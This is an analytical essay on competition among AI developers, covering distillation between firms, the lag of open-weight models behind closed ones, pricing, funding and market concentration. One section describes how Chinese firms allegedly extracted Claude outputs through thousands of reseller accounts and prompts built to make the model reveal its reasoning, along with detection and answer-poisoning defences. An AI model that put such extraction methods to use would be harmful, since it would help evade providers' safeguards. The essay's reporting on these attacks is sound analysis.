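Most of the public evidence on distillation between competitors comes from the firms and governments that object to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three firms bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the firms' prompts with unrelated requests.

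Anthropic identified the firms from internet addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure they used. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The account is specific, but it doesn't reproduce the metadata, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with these firms and supports the chip export controls that the post defends.

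If the numbers are right, the case against MiniMax is stronger than the case against DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, that would cost $1 million, less than 1 percent of the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. Lambert thinks this much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training. If DeepSeek's exchanges were the same length, it got only about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of the number needed to distil R1. DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models.

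The R&D budgets compared earlier aren't enough to determine how much followers save. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax's larger share of R&D spending on final runs is consistent with Anthropic's account. They also mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but give this little weight because a model can pick up the habit from AI-written text on the web.

In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three firms Anthropic had named. They called distillation the core of these firms' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also said DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

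Some details of the advisory don't fit so strong a claim. It says DeepSeek collected data for V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it lists include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after V3 and R1, so GPT-5 can have contributed only to later versions. The advisory also alleges that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. A timeline in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) implies that Fable 5 was on sale by about 9 June, and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes much longer than five weeks, so Moonshot probably used Fable 5's answers only late in post-training.

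Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in talks in July as a standard technique. Anthropic itself calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method" and says frontier developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot used includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone may download. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs.

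Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation had helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed US official said Washington saw it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits the technical evidence better. Distillation is cheap and improves post-training a lot, but a follower still needs a large base model, and Moonshot and DeepSeek have both built their own.

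### How far behind the followers are

The size of the gap depends on what one measures. Raschka uses the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

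These lags grow daily until a new model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind on release, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, so lags of two to six months are not new. A shorter lag also does not reliably indicate a wealthier company, since Amazon is far bigger than Moonshot and its open model was further behind.

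Other general measures show a similar lag. Epoch AI found that open models were an average of four months behind on its own index between January and May 2026. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind, using METR's measurements of the longest task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, for example 12 hours against 7.

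The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on an index of cyber tests, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on two slightly older models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

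There are several reasons to think that these figures understate the leaders' advantage.

- **Unreleased models.** All of these comparisons start from the day a closed model went on sale. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.
- **Training for the test.** *How far behind are open models?* compared models on nine tests with public questions and eight with private ones. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Distilled models may be especially prone to this, because a follower can choose prompts that resemble the tests.
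- **Looking backwards.** scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes between how long ago the leader had the follower's ability and how long the follower will need to match the leader's. The two are equal only if both improve at the same speed. Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the closed frontier to 368 by 3 December, about three months after Fable 5.1 reached 337. A follower moving at half that pace would need about six months to cover the same distance.

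Sources disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. By Mozilla's figures, the length of tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, and the gap would close in about eleven months if open and closed models both kept improving at their current rates. But Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". SemiAnalysis found that the open-closed gap has closed and reopened before. In its comparison, Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, but by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 had come within two points of GPT-4o.

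### Why the lag is so short

Followers catch up much sooner than their budgets alone would predict. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Without copying, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be three months behind only if training efficiency rose 10,000-fold a year, and the top of Epoch AI's range is 50-fold. Copying shrinks the compute gap that efficiency gains have to cover. This table applies the catch-up formula to a firm with a tenth of the leader's compute.

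| Compute that copying saves the follower | Wait if efficiency grows 3× a year | Wait if it grows 10× a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25 months | 12 months |
| Two thirds (a threefold saving) | 13 months | 6 months |
| Four fifths (a fivefold saving) | 8 months | 4 months |

If copying saves followers as much as Epoch AI thinks plausible, and efficiency grows at its best-guess rate, followers should trail the leaders by roughly the lags that researchers measure. This doesn't prove that copying explains the short lags. Followers may also get more out of their compute by concentrating on one or two models, while the leaders spread theirs over many products and risky experiments, and the tests may make the lags look shorter than they are. But efficiency growth alone clearly can't explain lags this short.

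### What a short lead does to the leader's costs

The earlier estimates for GPT-5 were about $500 million of gross profit a month and $5 billion of R&D. If competition cut that profit to $100 million a month once a rival matched the model, OpenAI would need 26 months to recover the R&D cost with a six-month lead, and 38 months with a three-month lead. No model stays on sale that long. Imitation therefore reduces the value of the leader's economies of scale, because the leader can spread the development cost only over what it sells while customers still have a reason to pay extra.

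Imitation could also weaken the leader's reason to invest. In this example the lead is worth $400 million a month, so a $5 billion model pays for itself only if the lead lasts more than a year. If the market were five times as large, the lead would be worth $2 billion a month and would need to last only two and a half months. Rapid growth in demand has so far let the leaders keep investing despite short leads, and slower growth would make that harder. They could respond by spending less on each model, but a leader that stops improving loses its premium within months.

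The leader can keep its premium by moving on to work that followers can't yet do. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes a market in which the price of a task collapses once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A firm competing this way has to pay for a new model every few months, which favours firms with large budgets even though none of them can keep relying on its last model.

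### How leaders try to slow imitation

Leaders can also try to lengthen their lead by making distillation harder. Anthropic has built software to detect the repetitive, coordinated prompts used for distillation. The company shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud providers, and has tightened checks on the education, security research and start-up accounts that resellers most often exploited. The agencies advise developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the stolen data less useful. An honest customer flagged by mistake would then pay for worse answers without knowing it.

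Developers can only partly hide a model's intermediate reasoning, which is the most useful part of its output for training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning from its outputs.

The surest way to prevent distillation is not to sell the model, or to sell it only to selected customers. On the GPT-5 figures, each month of delay would cost $500 million in gross profit. A developer might accept that loss if it can use the model to speed up its own research. But withholding a model protects its lead only until followers catch up by themselves. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* makes this argument about Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, on the grounds that freely available models are catching up in cybersecurity.

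Secrecy about methods works in a similar way and hurts the leader less, since customers don't need to know how a model works. Leaders can also rely on advantages that outsiders can't copy by prompting their models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will pull ahead in one area by using reinforcement learning directly on feedback from their users, which developers that give their models away get less of.

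### Who pays for open-weight models

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with the chips to run the model can sell access to it without bearing the fixed cost of developing it. An Epoch AI study of Chinese developers, which the journalist 张 summarised in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, shows how quickly developers lose sales as a result. On 26 August 2026 Z.ai released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and began selling access to it at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies can host the same model. Other hosts joined within hours. There were 12 of them a day later and 26 by 15 September, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. By then total use of the model had grown by 17 percent, but Z.ai's share had fallen from 88 percent to 22 percent.

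DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models. Its gross margin on selling access to its V4 models is an estimated 70 to 80 percent, so it keeps about $6 of every $100 customers spend to put towards development. Z.ai's margin on similar sales was under 25 percent in the first half of 2026.

Releasing the weights can still make sense for a firm that is short of chips. Krywko reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it couldn't serve them. Once the weights are released, other companies could run the model in their own data centres and serve far more users than Moonshot can. But it is difficult to get paid for this. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) reports that cloud companies usually pay nothing to host Chinese open-weight models. In July, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman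 says* (Dina, 2026) reported the bank's prediction that developers would start charging them. Moonshot's licence for K3 now requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million, and Moonshot has reportedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3. It is unclear whether such a licence would be enforceable, because the law hasn't settled who, if anyone, owns the copyright in a model's weights.

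For now, investors cover most of the difference. Six leading Chinese developers together earn about $10 billion a year, around a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax had a gross margin of 17.9 percent and spent 2.5 times its revenue on R&D. Z.ai raised more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) by selling shares. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* concludes that further expansion probably depends on the stock market, because state money is likely to go to chips rather than model developers.

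Large companies with other businesses are under less pressure to make money from their models. Alibaba and ByteDance can earn it from cloud services and advertising, and Amazon gains when customers rent its chips to run Ergo. These companies can also change their minds about releasing open models. Meta argued for open models in 2024, then prepared to keep its next ones closed, and by April 2026 planned to release open versions "eventually". If share prices fell and the specialists ran out of money, the supply of cheap models close to the frontier would depend mostly on such decisions by some of the industry's largest firms.

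## What spending, entry, prices and market shares show

If scaling laws give the largest firms a decisive advantage, four things should be visible in the industry by now:

- The developers with the biggest budgets have the best models.
- The number of developers at the frontier is shrinking.
- Newcomers are getting rarer.
- Profit margins rise with volume, because each sale has to cover less of the development cost.

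The evidence covers about a dozen companies over less than four years, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to December 2026. A strong effect should be visible in that much data, but a modest one could easily go undetected.

### Budgets and rankings

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The next table shows these estimates alongside September 2026 scores on the Intelligence Index, which combines tests run by Artificial Analysis. The scores are taken from the newsletter The Code, which reproduced them.

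| Developer | Compute, end of 2025 (90% range) | Best score, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 53 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million) | no model in the top six |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million) | 53 |
| Meta | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64 million) | 48 |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70 million) | no model in the top six |

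Anthropic tied with OpenAI using about two thirds as much compute, and Google ranked below Meta despite having nearly as much compute as OpenAI. The order then kept changing. *花数百亿美元赌AI，扎克伯格终于等到Meta的翻身仗？* (刘, 2026) reports that in October Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56, two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI was back in second place behind Anthropic.

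The scaling laws imply that budgets this similar should not determine how the firms rank. OpenAI's estimated compute was 1.5 times Anthropic's. If both used the same methods and put the same share of their compute into training, the Chinchilla formula would give Anthropic a reducible loss only 6 percent higher. At Epoch AI's best guess for training efficiency, a tenfold gain a year, Anthropic would offset its compute gap with OpenAI in two months, and xAI would in about five. Developers release models so often that the date of a firm's last release can affect its rank as much as a gap of this size.

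Larger differences in spending do show up in model rankings. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, and Z.ai's best model scored 44 in the September ranking. So budgets predict fairly well which companies are in the leading group, but poorly which of them leads it.

Anthropic's rise also suggests that a successful model can lead to higher spending. According to Epoch AI, its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its compute spending rose from about $3 billion to nearly $6 billion in the following quarter, after its model had already attracted customers. If spending and rankings match more closely in 2027, part of the reason will be that revenue from good models funds larger budgets.

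Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI used its larger compute supply as a selling point with investors. Amodei had described some competitors as "YOLO-ing", meaning gambling recklessly, and Kim thought Anthropic would suffer for underestimating demand. The underestimate led Anthropic to buy expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, but it kept its place in the rankings. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported weaker demand for OpenAI's shares because of its heavy spending.

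Meta's case comes closest to an experiment in what spending can achieve. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, yet its Llama 4 models disappointed that year. Perhaps half of its chips were being used to select posts and advertisements at the time. Meta then invested about $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, recruited its founder to lead a new laboratory, hired researchers from competitors on very large pay packages, and planned capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion for 2026. Fourteen months after the rebuilding began, Meta was two points behind the leader.

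Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attributes the recovery to a few very good researchers, each with a lot of compute. Since Meta hired the researchers and bought the chips at the same time, outsiders can't tell which mattered more. Some early users also found the model worse than they expected from its score. One paid $14.30 for a rocket scene and preferred the one that Moonshot's Kimi had made for $6.95.

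Meta may yet be a better test of scale. *SemiAnalysis：Meta AI有望半年内超越谷歌，与OpenAI、Anthropic形成三足鼎立* (卜) reports that SemiAnalysis forecast in mid-2026 that Meta would pass Google within six months and have more compute than OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of the year. Meta was ahead of Google on the Intelligence Index by September. If it stays ahead of its rivals, the case that larger budgets give firms an advantage will be stronger.

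A well-funded newcomer could still find chips. The five developers in the table had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide. The rest served cloud customers, recommendation systems and smaller developers. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, said in December 2025 that three companies controlled two thirds of AI compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). A newcomer can rent chips, but only from a few suppliers, some of which would also be its competitors.

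### How many developers there are, and who can still join

When Korinek and Vipra first surveyed the market in September 2023, GPT-4 had no equal. By November 2024, they counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. That number is less impressive than it looks, because rising efficiency was bound to help many firms surpass a standard set in March 2023.

The number of firms close to the current leader is a better measure of competition, and it has not fallen since November 2024. There were four then: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Meta and the Chinese developers Zhipu (now Z.ai), 01.AI and Alibaba were not far behind. Two years later, the main developers of closed models are the same four plus Meta, and Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba follow with open-weight models. 01.AI stopped pursuing the largest models in early 2025.

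The number of firms with competitive models hasn't grown with the market. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that generative AI revenue was $3 billion in 2023. Epoch AI quotes an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that it was running at around $175 billion a year by June 2026. If the cost of a competitive model had stayed the same, the formula √(*S*/*F*) implies that the market could support more than seven times as many firms. Instead, development budgets rose with revenue, as they do in Sutton's model of competition in quality. Investors' money complicates the comparison because it lets firms stay in the market before they cover their costs.

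xAI is the best evidence that newcomers can succeed. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and its Grok-2 ranked third 17 months later. Korinek and Vipra concluded that the market was contestable "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". Holding the position proved harder. xAI is now part of SpaceX, rents one of its data centres to Anthropic, and in September 2026 advertised Grok 4.7 mainly on its price.

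Other start-ups didn't last as independent developers of large models. In 2024, three of them lost their leaders to cloud companies within six months:

- In March, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection, which had raised $1.3 billion the year before. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's technology.
- In June, Amazon hired the founders of Adept and licensed its technology. Adept explained that continuing to build its own large models would have taken up too much of its attention in fundraising.
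- In August, Google hired back the founders of Character.AI, two of its former researchers, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

Adept's explanation fits the fixed-cost argument. But the cloud companies wanted the researchers at least as much as the models, so the deals are also evidence that talent matters.

Start-ups are still entering the market. Olson (2026) reported in October that Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, was preparing a powerful open-weight model. In November, Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, released a small open-weight model that scored 20 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Amazon and Microsoft have also entered with their own models.

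| Main source of money | Developers |
| --- | --- |
| A parent company's other businesses | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft AI, Alibaba |
| Customers and outside investors | OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax |
| Almost entirely outside investors | Reflection, Thinking Machines |

Even the second group relies on funding from the first, since Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet have all invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. Nvidia has its own reason to fund newcomers, because more developers means more buyers for its chips.

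Competing at the frontier costs much more than it did when xAI entered. Meta executives put the cost of developing a frontier model at tens of billions of dollars, and the cost of running a one-gigawatt cluster at about $15 billion a year. Zuckerberg had offered to spend $100 billion or $200 billion without knowing whether the plan would work, a risk Meta could take because of its advertising profits. Meta's return to the frontier is evidence of the advantage of having capital rather than of economies of scale in AI, because Meta was not spreading the cost of earlier models over more users.

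A company can also raise the capital it lacks from investors, as Anthropic has done. In late 2025 it projected a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to press accounts cited by Epoch AI. Without investors willing to accept that loss, it would have had a much smaller budget and possibly a worse model. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that the largest developers now plan infrastructure costing far more than their profits, although Epoch AI does not expect a shortage of finance to stop Anthropic soon. A newcomer with no revenue would have much less to show the same investors.

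### Prices and margins

Prices have fallen since GPT-4 gained competitors. OpenAI released seven updates to the model in under 20 months and cut its output price by 92 percent, often shortly after a competitor took first place on the leaderboard.

Competition moved even faster in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, within eight days in July, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all released models that cost no more per task than the $0.32 Z.ai had reached a week earlier. More capable models also became cheaper. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of its score for $1.04 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within three points for $0.94.

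In September, OpenAI released new versions of two models that halved the cost to its top business customers, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it said cost around 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that these releases removed much of Grok 4.7's price advantage a day after xAI launched it. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) puts mid-tier models at 90 percent of the capability of flagship models for one sixth of the cost.

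If serving gets cheaper as fast as prices fall, a price war leaves percentage margins unchanged, but a developer has to sell more tokens to recover the cost of a model. According to Mills, Citadel Securities found that cheaper tokens had raised usage enough for total spending on AI to grow. That helps the industry, but it helps a firm with few customers only if the firm gets its share of the new usage.

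The best models still command a premium. At their highest settings in October, Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 per task on the Intelligence Index and GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26, although the two had tied in September. Customers who pay more than twice as much for the same score either value something the index doesn't measure or haven't bothered to switch. But in August, *Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore* (Landymore, 2026) reported that customers' spending on Anthropic's flagship was levelling off because cheaper models did the work well enough. Anthropic's total revenue still rose by almost half that quarter.

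Anthropic's margin has risen with its volume. It lost more than its revenue in 2025 and roughly broke even in the middle of 2026. Comparisons between companies do not show the same pattern. OpenAI has around a billion users, many more than Anthropic, but SemiAnalysis put its operating margin at minus 100 percent, according to 卜. DeepSeek is far smaller, yet its gross margin on access to its V4 models is high. Gross margins leave out research, so they are always higher than operating margins. OpenAI's free users and its decision to spend heavily on future models account for some of the difference, and neither has anything to do with the slope of a scaling law.

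### Revenue shares and switching

OpenAI was the largest seller for most of this period, but a smaller company overtook it. The table uses Epoch AI's annualised revenue figures. OpenAI's first two figures are the combined total minus Anthropic's revenue.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's share of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2025 | $5.5 billion | $1 billion | 15% |
| Start of 2026 | $21 billion | $9 billion | 30% |
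| August 2026 | about $40 billion | about $65 billion | 62% |

Anthropic's revenue figures are somewhat inflated compared with OpenAI's because, when a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its own share. But even if a quarter of Anthropic's revenue belonged to the cloud companies, it would still have about $49 billion, more than OpenAI. Cloud sales also complicate any argument about distribution, because OpenAI reached more people directly, while Anthropic could sell through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which already had contracts with most large businesses.

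The market as a whole is less concentrated than it was in 2023. Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares, and US merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69 percent of spending on generative AI, counted by developer, so the index was at least 4,761. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 60 percent if the industry earned $175 billion a year, and a little over half if it earned $200 billion. Their shares alone give an index of 1,450 to 1,900, and the remaining firms would add to it. The market has therefore gone from far above the threshold to somewhere near it, although the two revenue estimates may not cover exactly the same products.

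The firms just below the top two earn far less. According to Epoch AI, every other company that mainly develops models, including Mistral and the Chinese start-ups, had annualised revenue below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. Google and Meta are harder to compare because they earn most of their money from other products and don't report revenue from their models separately.

A leader can lose market share without losing customers. OpenAI's revenue nearly doubled in the first seven months of 2026, but its share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue fell from 70 to 38 percent because most of the new spending went to Anthropic.

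In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, only 11 percent of companies had switched to another model provider over the previous year. Another 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same provider, and 23 percent had made no change. Market shares still shifted quickly. Menlo estimates that between the end of 2023 and mid-2025, OpenAI's share of business spending on access to models fell from 50 to 25 percent, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 32 percent. When growth slows, the low rate of switching could start to protect whichever firm is ahead.

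Some customers do switch readily. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026, and within weeks it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, where usage rose 172 percent in one week. OpenRouter's users are not typical, since they use it partly because it lets them change models easily. Larger American companies have also turned to Chinese open-weight models. In a November 2026 report covered by The Record, the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They said companies chose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They called this a security risk and warned that replacing the models later could take years.

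Chinese developers have gained much more usage than revenue, since they earn little when other companies run their models. Cheap models therefore take routine work from the leading firms and limit what those firms can charge for it, but don't earn their developers enough to build frontier models.

### What regulators have found, and what a bust might do

Competition authorities have looked mainly at the ties between AI developers and cloud companies, and less at the cost of training. In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team could count as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Between then and March 2025, it decided that Amazon's and Alphabet's partnerships with Anthropic, and Microsoft's with OpenAI, did not qualify for a merger investigation.

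US Federal Trade Commission staff studied the same three partnerships and warned in January 2025 that the deals could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, make it expensive for the cloud companies' AI partners to change providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about those partners. The staff did not find that anyone had broken the law. Since then OpenAI has signed contracts with several more cloud companies, so the concern about lock-in seems somewhat weaker.

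Critics of the industry go further. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that large technology companies can bear losses until the market turns in their favour, and that cloud companies gain from demand for AI whichever developer succeeds. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) predicts that the large technology companies will repeat the exclusionary practices that protected their internet businesses. Neither argument depends on scaling laws, since a rich company could outlast its competitors in any business that loses money for years. This is one reason the presence of rich companies in AI is weak evidence about returns to compute.

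Another worry is that AI developers may treat the companies that build on their models unfairly. In May 2026, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant developers. It proposed that regulators bar them from using prices, speed or quality of service to hold back application companies that compete with them. Within five months, Meta had overtaken two of the three on the Intelligence Index. A rule that listed the three firms by name would have been out of date, but any leading developer that competes with its own customers would have the same conflict of interest.

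A fall in demand could concentrate the market more than any scaling law has so far. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares AI with the railways and warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a crash unless regulators act first. After the American financial panic of 1893, bankers led by J. P. Morgan reorganised many bankrupt railways into a few large systems. The railways were still worth running, but their owners couldn't pay for them. AI developers with long contracts for compute could end up in the same position. Baer and Wheeler (2026), in *Too little, too late*, argue that antitrust cases move too slowly for technology markets, and in a crash regulators would also find it hard to oppose a buyer if the alternative was closure.

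Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) likewise predicted that start-ups would contract if their funders lost faith. Its main reason was that language models had reached a plateau, a claim that progress in 2026 has contradicted. But funders could also lose faith while models keep improving, if competition left too little profit to repay them.

In a crash, the companies that spend the most on models could be the first to lose their independence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both ordered far more compute than they could pay for from their profits. Their most likely buyers would be the companies that already own the data centres and have other sources of income, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet.
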